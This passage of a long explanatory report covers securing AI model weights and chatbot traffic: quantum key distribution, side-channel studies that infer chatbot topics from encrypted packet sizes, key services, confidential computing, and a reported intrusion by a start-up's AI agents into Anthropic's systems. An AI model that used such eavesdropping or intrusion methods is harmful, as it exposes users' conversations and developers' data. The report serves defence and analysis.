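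3. It sends B a bright pulse with the polarisation it found, at 1.5 times the strength needed to trigger a detector.
4. If B measures in the same basis, the whole pulse hits one detector, which clicks. If B uses the other basis, each detector gets half the light, or 0.75 times the necessary strength, and neither clicks.

B therefore records a bit only when it uses the eavesdropper's basis. Sifting then keeps only the bits for which B's basis also matched A's, so the eavesdropper has the correct value of every bit in the key and causes no errors. B misses half of the pulses, but most photons are normally lost in the fibre anyway.

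Researchers from Norway and Germany showed in 2010 that they could control the detectors of two commercial systems in this way. The following year, a team copied the whole key from a research system on a 290-metre fibre in Singapore. Manufacturers have since added countermeasures, and researchers have defeated some of them.

Measurement-device-independent QKD protects against attacks on detectors. A and B both send pulses to a station between them, which measures each pair together and announces only how the two bits relate. An eavesdropper who controls the detectors learns only what the station announces publicly. Twin-field QKD has the same advantage and can be fast. Dong and colleagues reached 1.57 Mb/s over 201 km. A flaw in A's or B's laser could still leak the key.

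With device-independent QKD, A and B do not have to trust the inner workings of the lasers and detectors, because they test entangled particles and calculate from the results how much an outsider could know about the key. They must still keep the devices from sending their results out of the building. The method is extremely slow. In 2022 a team at Oxford produced 95,628 secret bits in about eight hours, or 3.3 bits per second, between two devices in the same laboratory. The Chinese experiment of early 2026 collected 1.2 million entangled pairs over 11 km of fibre in 624 hours, with an estimated yield of 0.112 secret bits per pair. At that rate, one 256-bit key takes about 71 minutes. Over 100 km, the team showed only that a long enough run would produce some key.

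Ivezic reports that the NSA's new argument in October 2026 was that certified security can erode in the field. A certificate applies to a device as the laboratory tested it, but lasers age and temperatures change. Attackers can also alter the hardware. In experiments published in 2020, researchers used a powerful laser to damage the filters that dim A's pulses, so that they permanently dimmed them less. Brighter pulses contain more spare photons, which an eavesdropper can keep. Software doesn't wear out like this, although it has bugs, such as the 2023 timing leaks in Kyber. Continuous monitoring would catch only the changes in a QKD device that its designers anticipated.

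### Interruptions

QKD stops producing keys when the error rate gets too high, so anyone who can disturb the fibre can stop key production. The NSA considers this a serious denial-of-service risk.

This objection is the easiest to answer for a link that uses AES. An attacker can also cut an ordinary cable, and A and B can store keys in advance. If they change two 256-bit keys every minute, they will use 1.5 million stored bits in two days without QKD. The Toshiba unit described earlier could produce that reserve in 49 seconds at its slowest measured rate. When the reserve runs out, the link has to stop or continue with a post-quantum key alone. It must not fall back to elliptic curves, because an attacker could then disturb the fibre to force the link to use the weaker method.

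### What governments advise and what they build

The NSA's advice covers systems with especially strict requirements. In its 2020 guidance, quoted in The Quantum Insider's *NSA Says Quantum Key Distribution Are Currently Impractical for Protecting National Security*, the NSA accepts that owners of other systems may be able to tolerate some uncertainty. Britta Hale, the US Department of Defense's director of post-quantum cryptography, told FedTech that the department does not currently allow QKD for distributing keys or for protecting confidentiality, authenticity or integrity.

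The NCSC won't support QKD for British government or military use. It tells other organisations not to rely on QKD alone for their keys, and doesn't count it as evidence of security in its standard assessment of data in transit. It also warns that combining quantum and conventional equipment makes a system more complex and gives attackers more ways in.

In a joint 2024 paper, the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies concluded that QKD is practical only in niche cases and that its security is not yet mature enough. They gave priority to post-quantum cryptography and pre-shared symmetric keys.

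The NSA and GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, give their own governments the same advice. The European agencies also agree with them about QKD, though they disagree about hybrid key exchange. These are reasons to trust the advice, even though the NSA and GCHQ also intercept other people's traffic.

China has gone furthest in deploying quantum key distribution. Its national network covers more than 10,000 km, with 145 backbone nodes and 20 city networks in 17 provinces, and connects to the Jinan-1 satellite through six ground stations. The backbone relies on trusted nodes, about one every 70 km. In 2022, South Korea finished the first phase of a network that joins 48 government organisations over 800 km. All 27 EU countries have signed up to EuroQCI, a plan for a European network of fibre and satellite links.

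Governments make these investments partly to build an industry, so they aren't good evidence that QKD is the better way to protect data. The British government aims to have the world's most advanced quantum network by 2035, even though its security agency rejects QKD for official use. DSIT says QKD provides early business for quantum companies and experience for later networks, which could link quantum computers and sensors. China isn't relying on QKD alone either. It called for submissions of post-quantum algorithms between October 2025 and June 2026, according to GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*.

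The study for DSIT found few QKD users outside universities. The researchers wanted to interview at least 15, lowered the target to 10 and ended up with six. All the uses they identified, in banking and aerospace, were research, test networks or pilots. The 38 interviewees came mostly from Britain and the rest of Europe, so the study provides little evidence about China or South Korea. Ten of the interviewees supplied QKD equipment or parts, and 15 were academics, many of whom work on QKD. Yet most interviewees weren't convinced that anyone needs it to counter quantum computers.

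### An AI model on the Shanxi power grid

One trial has used QKD to protect the weights of an AI model on a working network. *Quantum Communication Networks for Secure Foundation Model Distribution Across Shanxi Power Grid*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues, describes the 30-day test in April and May 2024. All six researchers work for the Chinese state grid company. Their model had 500 million weights, took up about 2 GB and was trained on three years of grid measurements.

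The researchers connected a hub in the city of Taiyuan to five other sites over links of 50, 80, 120, 150 and 180 km. The 580 km in the paper's summary is the sum of these lengths. Each link used the BB84 protocol with decoy states. The system split the model into 1 MB pieces, encrypted the most sensitive ones with AES-256 and stored each piece at three sites. It refreshed its keys every 24 hours.

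| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Key rate, 50 km link | 4.5 kb/s |
| Key rate, 180 km link | 0.5 kb/s |
| Error rate across the links | 3.2 to 11.4% |
| AES-256 encryption speed | 85 MB/s |
| Availability | 99.2% |

These key rates are ample for AES, since even the slowest link produces a 256-bit key in about half a second. They are far too low for a one-time pad, because the fastest link would have needed 41 days to produce 2 GB of key, longer than the whole trial. Liu and colleagues say their system gives the model information-theoretic security, meaning protection against an attacker with unlimited computing power. That could be true only of the keys, because the system encrypted the weights with AES.

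The longest link, at 180 km, was at or near its limit. The system stops creating keys when errors exceed 11 per cent, and this link approached or crossed that threshold for 48 hours in total, mostly in warm or bad weather. Interruptions typically lasted two to four hours. By Shor and Preskill's formula, no secret key remains at 11 per cent errors, so it seems unlikely that the link could safely deliver 0.5 kb/s at error rates around that level. The researchers measured the 99.2 per cent availability by checking every five seconds whether the machines responded. A machine can respond while its link produces no key, so this figure doesn't show how often the links produced keys.

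Liu and colleagues compared their system with RSA-2048, AES-256 and a combination of the two, but not with ML-KEM or any other post-quantum method. They scored QKD 10 out of 10 for quantum resistance and AES-256 only 4, although their own system uses AES-256 to encrypt the most important weights. They didn't report any attack on the equipment or a full comparison of costs.

At 85 MB per second, encrypting the one-terabyte example would take about 3.3 hours, while sending it over the 400-gigabit link would take 20 seconds. The encryption was slow because it ran on ordinary processors that were busy with other work, not because of QKD. The trial shows that QKD can supply keys to an AI storage system outside a laboratory for a month, but not that those keys protected the model better than post-quantum keys would have.

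### Sending weights as light

Researchers at MIT have proposed using quantum physics to protect the weights themselves. In their design, a server sends its weights to a client as faint light, and the client can calculate with them but learns very little about their values. A hospital could then run a company's model on medical images without sending the company the images. *Quantum-secure multiparty deep learning* (Sulimany, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024) analyses the method with mathematics from QKD.

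Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying weights by inputs and adding the results. If the weights are 3 and 1 and the client's inputs are 0.6 and 0.8, the client needs 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

1. The server encodes the weights in the strength and phase of two laser pulses. Phase is the position of a light wave within its cycle.
2. The client sends the pulses through optical parts that it has set to 0.6 and 0.8. These mix the light so that one pulse now carries 2.6 and the other carries −1.8.
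3. The client amplifies the first pulse, measures part of it and puts the rest back. It leaves the other pulse alone.
4. The client reverses the mixing and returns the light to the server, which measures how much noise it has gained.

The result doesn't reveal the weights, since 1 and 2.5 would also give 2.6. To find them, the client would have to measure the other pulse too, which would add noise. The server assumes all the extra noise came from an attempt to steal weights and calculates the most the client could have learned. A and B use the error rate in QKD in much the same way.

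An honest client adds some noise as well. Measured in units of the natural quantum noise of laser light, the extra noise on each pulse is (2 − 2/G)x², where G is the amplification and x is the client's input for that pulse. The inputs are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. With G = 3, the two pulses in the example gain 0.48 and 0.85 units. In a layer with hundreds of inputs, the same total is spread over so many pulses that the average gain is less than 0.01. The server can also learn a little about the client's data from the noise, because pulses with larger inputs gain more.

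Sulimany and colleagues simulated the method on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. Their network had 784 inputs, 784 units in the middle and 10 outputs, with about 620,000 weights in total. It got 98 per cent of the digits right in an ordinary calculation and more than 96 per cent with the simulated light, using an average of under four photons per weight. The client could learn at most 0.1 bits about each weight, and the server at most 0.01 bits about each input.

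Those limits assume that no light is lost. On a normal local or city network, where losses can reach 6 dB, the client could learn as much as 4 bits per weight. Models usually need about 8 bits per weight, but the researchers note that the best compression methods use only 1, so 4 bits might be enough to build a usable copy. They expect larger layers to leak less.

The simulation also left out much of what a real attacker could do. The analysis covers only clients that attack each pulse separately, and the limits apply to a single use of the model. For repeated use, the researchers suggest sending different weights each time that give the same answers. The lead researcher acknowledges in *Quantum-Secured AI* (Sulimany and Trajtenberg-Mills, 2026) that the noise check mainly detects cheating afterwards, when a dishonest client already has whatever it measured.

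Nobody has reported building the complete system. Optical losses limit the necessary hardware to a few dozen pulses at a time, far fewer than the simulated network needs. As of February 2026, a laboratory prototype was still a future step. In MIT News' *New security protocol shields data from attackers during cloud-based computation*, Eleni Diamanti, a quantum researcher in Paris who wasn't involved in the work, called the combination clever but said she wanted to see how it performs with imperfect equipment.

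Speed would be a further challenge for large models, because the server has to resend the weights each time the client uses them. At two weights per pulse and a billion pulses per second, sending a trillion weights takes more than eight minutes. A language model that uses all trillion weights for every word fragment it writes would need that long for each fragment.

### Cost and coverage

Morgan Stern, who leads the NSA's work on quantum resistance, says in the agency's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* that organisations can often run post-quantum methods on their existing hardware. The migration still takes a lot of work, but the same software then protects every connection that supports it.

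Each QKD link needs its own pair of devices, so connecting ten data centres directly to each other would take 45 links and 90 devices. In Shanxi, the specification for each unit called for up to 500 watts of power, cooling that kept the temperature within 2 °C, backup power and round-the-clock surveillance. Public prices for complete systems are scarce, but the NSA says post-quantum cryptography typically costs less and has better-understood risks.

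| Link | Post-quantum software | QKD |
|---|---|---|
| Two data centres 80 km apart | Yes | Yes, with devices at both ends |
| Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Yes | With relays or satellites, or at very low key rates |
| Developer to a partner's cloud | If the partner has upgraded | If the partner installs devices |
| User's phone or laptop to the provider | Yes | No practical way |

QKD doesn't suit AI traffic very well. Model weights travel over the fixed routes that QKD needs, but they keep their value for only about two years, and ML-KEM is very unlikely to fail in that time. Personal prompts would benefit much more from a key that nobody can recover later, but they start on phones and laptops that QKD can't reach, so an eavesdropper near the user could still record the ordinary connection.

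This leaves few suitable links. One example is a link that a hospital chain regularly uses to copy patient records between two sites for AI training. Another is a link between data centres that carries many users' prompts in one encrypted tunnel.

### Combining QKD with post-quantum cryptography

Most of the people interviewed for DSIT expect organisations to use QKD as an extra layer beside post-quantum cryptography. For the transfer of weights from A to B, this could work as follows:

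1. The QKD devices create keys continuously and store them at both sites, each with an identification number.
2. A's encryption device requests a key and sends its number to B. B's device asks for the key with the same number.
3. A and B also run an ML-KEM exchange and authenticate it with post-quantum signatures.
4. Both sides hash the two keys together and use the result for AES.

An eavesdropper then has to learn both keys. The quantum key still protects recorded traffic if someone breaks ML-KEM in 2040, and ML-KEM protects it if B's detectors turn out to be faulty.

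ETSI GS QKD 014, from the European telecoms standards body, already defines how encryption devices request quantum keys, and IPsec has a standard way to mix in an extra symmetric key. Quantum Xchange's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Glossary* describes a company product that uses the ETSI interface to combine the two kinds of key. The interface delivers each key over a TLS connection inside the building. If that connection relies on elliptic curves, an intruder who records it may later recover the quantum key without touching the fibre, so the TLS connection needs a post-quantum key exchange too.

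A developer that wants a second layer of protection has cheaper options than QKD. Adding Classic McEliece requires no new hardware and adds half a megabyte to each transfer, though its security still depends on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. The developer could avoid mathematical key exchange by having a trusted employee carry a drive full of random keys from A to B. Using two 256-bit keys per second takes about 2 GB a year, so a 20 GB file would last ten years. Both sites would have to delete each key after use, and anyone who secretly copied the drive could read all the traffic until the developer replaced it. QKD avoids that risk by generating keys as they are needed, but the developer would have to decide whether that is worth the price of the equipment and the difficulty of checking that it works as designed.

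## What can an eavesdropper learn without breaking the encryption?

Encrypting a link with a post-quantum or quantum key doesn't hide how much data crosses it, or when. Security researchers call the study of these patterns traffic analysis. It reveals little about a large file like the one-terabyte set of weights, but it can reveal a lot about a conversation with a chatbot, because most chatbots send their answers a word or so at a time.

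### Why the size shows

TLS encryption adds a fixed overhead to a message's length. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example in which a model starts an answer with the tokens "Port" and "ug", sent in packets of 95 and 93 bytes. An eavesdropper can subtract the fixed 91 bytes to get 4 and 2, the number of letters in each token.

The TLS records in a file transfer are all the same size, so an eavesdropper learns only the total size. A 500-token answer streamed one token at a time reveals 500 sizes that depend on the wording, as well as the time between packets. The provider could avoid this by sending the whole answer at once, but at 20 milliseconds per token the user would wait ten seconds for the first word.

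The method used to establish the key does not change what an eavesdropper can learn from message lengths. AES output has the same length whether the key came from an elliptic curve exchange, ML-KEM or QKD. The hybrid handshake is larger, but by the same amount for every connection. Even a one-time pad reveals the message's length, because its ciphertext is as long as the message. An eavesdropper who uses traffic analysis also does not need to store recordings and wait for a quantum computer.

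### From token lengths to sentences

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) showed that an eavesdropper can use token lengths to guess an answer's text. Lengths alone fit too many sentences to identify the right one. For example, completing "She has a … and a …" with a four-letter and a five-letter noun gives nearly 800,000 possibilities. The researchers therefore trained language models on more than half a million GPT-4 answers to predict likely wording from the lengths, using each guessed sentence as context for the next.

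Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27 per cent of answers accurately and inferred the topic of 53 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly higher figures, shows that these results apply roughly to an answer's first sentence, where assistants use many stock phrases. For whole answers, they counted 38 per cent as successes but got only 0.27 per cent exactly right. On traffic captured from OpenAI and Microsoft services, success on the first sentence ranged from 18 to 53 per cent. When they trained the same system on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4 answers, it succeeded only 5 per cent of the time.

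The definition of success was also generous. In one case counted as a success, the original answer was about foods that help with mental focus and productivity, but the reconstruction was about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation. Cloudflare reproduced the published examples but found that accuracy varied widely on other answers and models. It also noted that an attacker can't check which guesses are right.

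### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know whether someone is discussing a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals this for 28 models from major providers, using the legality of money laundering as the subject. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it, sent each one to every model 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for the test.

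They scored each classifier on how well it found the target conversations without flagging others. A perfect score is 100 per cent, and guessing gives about 50. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97 per cent. The best scores were 82 to 84 for Google's Gemini models and 71 to 78 for Amazon's Nova models. Packet sizes alone were usually enough to identify the target conversations, while classifiers that used only timing did much worse.

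These were single questions on one subject, captured under controlled conditions. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more, but say varied traffic and network noise could make the attack less accurate.

### One conversation in 10,000

When the target is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it does well on a balanced test. Suppose an eavesdropper monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are on a sensitive topic, and the classifier catches 90 of them. The share of its flags that are wrong then depends on its false-positive rate, which is the share of ordinary conversations it flags by mistake.

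| False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

If the topic occurs one time in 10,000, even a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. For about half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate must also be as low as one in 10,000.

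McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to this ratio and reported that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper who settled for catching 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations on the target topic would flag no others. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) calls this a practical threat but warns that the limited test data makes the projection uncertain.

That uncertainty is large. The published percentages imply that each test included about 2,340 ordinary conversations, so "100 per cent" means that none of them caused a false alarm. With OpenAI's o1-mini, a single false alarm is enough to lower the projected share of correct flags to 10.5 per cent when the classifier catches half the targets. Even with no false alarms in 2,340 conversations, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 780. At that rate, if an eavesdropper caught 20 per cent of the targets, only 1.5 per cent of the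 flags would be correct.

A poor classifier can still be useful to a government. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, it narrows a million conversations down to 1,090, of which one in 12 is on the topic. Investigators could then investigate those users by other means, although most would have been flagged by mistake. A classifier can also be more reliable if the eavesdropper already suspects someone. If one in ten of that person's conversations is on the topic, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent is correct in about 91 per cent of the cases it flags.

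### Patterns from faster decoding

Many providers speed up their models with speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step. Several tokens go out together if the draft is right, but only one may go out if it is wrong. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bigger bursts than unusual ones, and the sequence of bursts depends on the text.

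In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the resulting timing differences to tell, for example, medical advice from coding help on open-source systems with more than 90 per cent precision. On ChatGPT and Claude they could distinguish between specific messages or infer the user's language. An attacker who interfered actively could also recover phone or credit card numbers from messages on open-source systems.

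Packet sizes are a steadier signal than timing, because a busy network changes the timing but not the sizes. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) set up a server more than 1,500 miles from the user and tried to tell which of 50 known medical questions the user had asked. With the model's randomness set low, they identified the question 77.6 per cent of the time from packet sizes and 14.4 per cent of the time from timing. Random guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time. At a higher randomness setting, accuracy from packet sizes fell to 24 per cent.

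The eavesdropper in that test knew the exact wording of all 50 questions. In separate tests on three other speculative decoding systems, Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, and the best accuracy ranged from 19 to 40 per cent depending on the system.

### Conversations, models and agents

Later studies combined these signals. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of delivering a chatbot and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves. Against the other six, its attack identified which of ten medical or legal topics a conversation was about with 73 to 98 per cent accuracy, and recovered on average about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompt.

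Those conditions favoured the attacker, who knew which application the victim was using and could send it thousands of similar questions beforehand. The prompts also followed a fixed structure. The results apply best to a specialised service, such as a symptom checker, where users ask similar questions.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 60,000 exchanges with ten models and identified the model from the encrypted traffic with 97.7 per cent accuracy. Using only the encrypted traffic from the answers, they correctly sorted unfamiliar prompts into six categories, such as code or summaries, 67 per cent of the time.

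They also studied teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task, including contract analysis and bug fixing. Traffic between the agents and their model revealed the kind of task up to 90.7 per cent of the time. An eavesdropper who saw only one agent's traffic could still identify it 66.5 to 78 per cent of the time. However, the researchers ran fairly small models on their own server, and the classifier always chose from a fixed list. A real eavesdropper would also encounter unfamiliar models and tasks.

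Employers can use the same methods to find AI agents that staff run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites AgentPrint, a system that recognises which agent produced a stream of encrypted traffic. AgentPrint scored 0.866, where 1 is perfect.

### Padding, grouping and filler

Providers can pad each packet by a random or fixed amount, send several tokens together, or mix in filler packets. In the table below, McDonald and Bar Or's figures are classifier scores, on which guessing would get about 50 per cent. Wei and colleagues' figures are the accuracy of identifying which of 50 questions was asked, on the most exposed system they tested. Guessing would be right 2 per cent of the time.

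| Defence | Before | After | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data per token | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | 100% | 27% | 5 to 8 times the text | Wei and colleagues |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Short delay | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Groups of 20 decoding steps | 100% | 52% | Longer delay | Wei and colleagues |
| Filler packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2 to 3 times the traffic | McDonald and Bar Or |
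| Padding to 1,024 bytes | 100% | 2% | 230 times the text | Wei and colleagues |

McDonald and Bar Or took these figures from GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. At 20 milliseconds per token, the first token in each group waits 80 milliseconds, which few readers would notice.

Fixed-size padding increases traffic by a factor of roughly 5 to 11, or 230 if only the text is counted and not the data that already surrounds each token. Zhang and colleagues measured 102 bytes of this surrounding data per packet in DeepSeek's chatbot and 264 bytes per group of tokens in its programming interface. For a billion answers a day of 500 tokens each, the padding comes to about 512 terabytes a day. This averages 47 gigabits per second, about an eighth of what the example's 400-gigabit link can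 carry. A large provider could handle the extra traffic, though users on slow or metered connections might object.

Even if every packet is the same size, an eavesdropper can still see the number of packets and their timing. When Pouryousef and colleagues ignored all size information, they still identified the agents' task 54 to 59 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

Constant-rate sending hides these patterns too. The server sends a packet of the same size at fixed intervals and fills it with random data when it has no text to send. An eavesdropper sees only when the session starts and ends. With a 1,200-byte packet every 20 milliseconds, a ten-minute session uses 36 megabytes, even if the answers contain only a few kilobytes of text. McDonald and Bar Or preferred filler packets because they don't delay the text.

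### Which providers use these defences?

Cloudflare added random padding in March 2024, after hearing from Weiss and colleagues. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined, and several never replied. Anthropic and Google already sent tokens in groups, probably for reasons unrelated to security. The Whisper Leak scores for all 28 models date from before the fixes.

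Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its Azure service no longer practical, and the base-rate calculation supports this for rare topics. Before the fixes, Azure's versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had scores of 90 and 93 per cent, close to the 92.9 that remained after padding. If one conversation in 10,000 had been on the target topic, an eavesdropper who caught a tenth of those conversations would have been right about only 1 to 2 per cent of the conversations they flagged. The argument is weaker when the person being watched is already under suspicion.

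A provider's padding may also not protect the whole path to the user. Many companies build their own chatbots on another provider's model. Their server receives the padded answer, removes the padding and often sends the text on token by token, so Zhang and colleagues could attack the connection between that server and the user as if the provider had added no padding. Developers can also disable OpenAI's padding, which is on by default, to save bandwidth if they trust their network, according to the documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*.

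Microsoft suggests that users turn off streaming where possible, use a virtual private network (VPN) and avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks. A VPN keeps the local network from seeing which service someone is using, but it doesn't necessarily disguise the traffic pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research that identified users' activity even over Tor, a network built for anonymity.

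Cloudflare saw no malicious use of the token-length attack, and iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had exploited Whisper Leak. But such eavesdropping, like recording, would be hard to detect.

### Weight transfers and training runs

A weight transfer is certain to reveal only the file size. An eavesdropper on the link between A and B can count the encrypted bytes, subtract the small TLS overhead and find that the file is one terabyte. That suggests a trillion weights at one byte each, or 500 billion at two bytes. The values of the weights don't affect the record sizes, so the traffic pattern doesn't help anyone copy the model.

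Other conclusions are guesses. A terabyte sent to several data centres on the same evening could be a new model about to launch or a routine backup. If the file is compressed, its size is a less reliable guide to the number of weights.

A training run spread over two sites might reveal more, because the sites must exchange gradients repeatedly. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds on the example link. In principle, an eavesdropper could count the bursts to follow the run's progress, estimate the model's size from their volume and recognise a crash from a long gap. This is an inference from how training works rather than a measurement of real traffic. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, and unrelated data on the same link would obscure the pattern.

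Constant-rate sending is more practical here than for chatbots, because a developer that leases a fibre between A and B pays for the capacity even when it is unused. The encryption devices could constantly fill the link with random data and replace some of it with weights or gradients when needed. An eavesdropper would then see the same 400 gigabits per second on the day of a launch as on any other day.

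## What happens when the machine at either end is compromised?

Encryption on the link protects the weights only between data centres A and B. The receiving server in B decrypts each record as it arrives, so after 20 seconds it holds the whole terabyte in readable form. An intruder who controls that server can get the weights in several ways:

1. Copy the decrypted file from memory or disk.
2. Copy the AES keys from memory while the connection is open, and use them on a recording of the link.
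3. Wait until B stores the file in encrypted form, then request the storage key in the server's name.

An intruder in data centre B doesn't break any cipher, so it makes no difference whether A and B agreed on their keys with elliptic curves, ML-KEM or quantum key distribution. Data centre A is as exposed as B because it holds the original file.

### Key services

Operators usually keep storage keys away from the files they protect. A key-management service does this with two layers of keys:

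1. A server in A picks a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the terabyte with it.
2. The key service encrypts the data key with a master key and returns the result, called a wrapped key.
3. The server stores the wrapped key next to the file and deletes the plain one.
4. When B needs the weights, its server sends the wrapped key to the service and proves its identity. The service checks that this server has permission, logs the request and returns the plain data key.

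The service handles only 32 bytes per file, however large the file is. To replace the master key, it re-encrypts those 32 bytes instead of the whole file.

The master key sits in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts internally and never outputs the key. An intruder on B's server can't copy the master key, but can use the server's credentials to send the same request as in step 4 and get the same data key. The key service still helps because it records requests and can refuse unusual ones, such as a request for the weights when nobody has scheduled a transfer.

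### Stolen credentials and infected suppliers

Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that people and programs use to prove who they are. In August 2025, attackers stole tokens that connected Drift, a sales chatbot, to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Cloudflare was one of the victims, and the attackers took the text of its customer support cases. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, said the attackers' requests looked like normal Salesforce activity because the credentials were genuine. Encrypting the connections could not have prevented this, because the attackers were at one end of them.

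In a supply-chain attack, an attacker alters something the developer installs, such as a software library, a programming tool or a firmware update. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists supply-chain attacks among six main routes to the company's model weights, along with infected staff devices, physical break-ins and misconfigured cloud services. Anthropic requires signed code changes, checks signatures when it builds software and lets only approved programs run on staff devices. A signature shows who released an update, but an attacker who gets into the supplier's build system can produce a malicious update with a valid signature.

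### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through ordinary third-party software for administration, sales, human resources and IT (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

| Reached | Not reached, according to Anthropic |
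|---|---|
| Salaries and job offers | Model weights |
| Meeting transcripts | Source code |
| Internal messages, some about advanced models | Customers' conversations with Claude |

Monakhova, in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic*, adds that the agents also reached customers' personal data.

Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic aprovechando fallos* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws and accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Neither company has named the software or the flaws.

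The right-hand column relies on Anthropic's own account, but nothing in Cathedral's reported findings contradicts it. The outcome suggests that Anthropic keeps its business software well apart from the machines that hold its weights. The intrusion could still have helped a spy. Messages about advanced models may contain algorithmic insights, and salary data and meeting transcripts would help someone choose which employee to bribe or impersonate.

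Someone with unauthorised access to a running model may not need its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a report that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos, a restricted model, since the day of its limited release (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model*, 2026).

### How confidential computing works

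Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights unreadable even to someone who controls B's server. Cloud servers usually run several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, under a program called a hypervisor. Normally the hypervisor can read all their memory. With confidential computing, the processor blocks that access and encrypts a virtual machine's data whenever it leaves the chip for main memory.

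*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, describes a design that sets the trust boundary at the processor's package. It treats the memory chips, the wires to them, attached devices and all other software on the server as untrusted.

A also needs evidence that B is using memory encryption, because an operator could run the weights on an ordinary server and claim that it was a protected one. Each chip therefore has a hardware root of trust, a secret fixed in the silicon during manufacture, from which it derives a signing key. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key. When a virtual machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads. The chip can sign this hash, called a measurement, in a report that others can check. This process is called attestation.

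AMD also ties the signing key to the firmware version, so that a server can't run old, flawed firmware and report that it is up to date. The chip hashes a secret seed up to 255 times, with fewer rounds for newer firmware (Shen and Qin, 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*). Version 10 gets the value after 245 rounds, and version 11 gets the value after 244. Someone who steals version 10's value would have to reverse a hash to find version 11's, which is infeasible.

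### Releasing the key to approved software only

A developer can combine attestation with a key service, so that B receives the terabyte in encrypted form and gets the data key only if it passes a check:

1. A encrypts the file with a data key, gives the key to the key service and sends the encrypted file to B.
2. B starts a confidential virtual machine, which creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, in its protected memory.
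3. The key service sends the virtual machine a random number.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the software's measurement, the firmware version, the random number and a hash of the new public key. The graphics chip signs a report of its own.
5. The key service checks both signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It compares the measurements with a list of approved software and rejects outdated firmware.
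6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the data key, then the weights, and loads them onto the graphics chips.

The random number prevents B from reusing an old report. The hash of the public key binds the report to the encrypted channel. Without this hash, an intruder could open a connection from an unprotected server and pass on a genuine report from a protected one, and the key service would approve the report and send the key to the wrong machine. With the hash, only the virtual machine that the report describes can decrypt the reply. TLS connections can use the same method if the report contains a hash of the server's TLS key.

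Attestation shows which program is running but not that the program is safe. If the approved software has a bug that lets users read its memory, B will pass every check and still leak the weights.

### Intel, AMD and NVIDIA systems

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, so most existing software can run in them with few changes. Intel's older Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect a piece of a program, called an enclave. On AMD chips, a separate small processor manages the memory keys and signs the attestation reports.

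NVIDIA's confidential mode extends the protection of a confidential virtual machine to the GPU. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, blocks the rest of the server from reading its memory and encrypts its traffic with the CPU. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory, but that memory sits in the same package as the GPU's processor and is much harder to tap than ordinary memory modules. The GPU still depends on the virtual machine, which runs on an Intel or AMD processor, because the weights arrive there and software there prepares the prompts.

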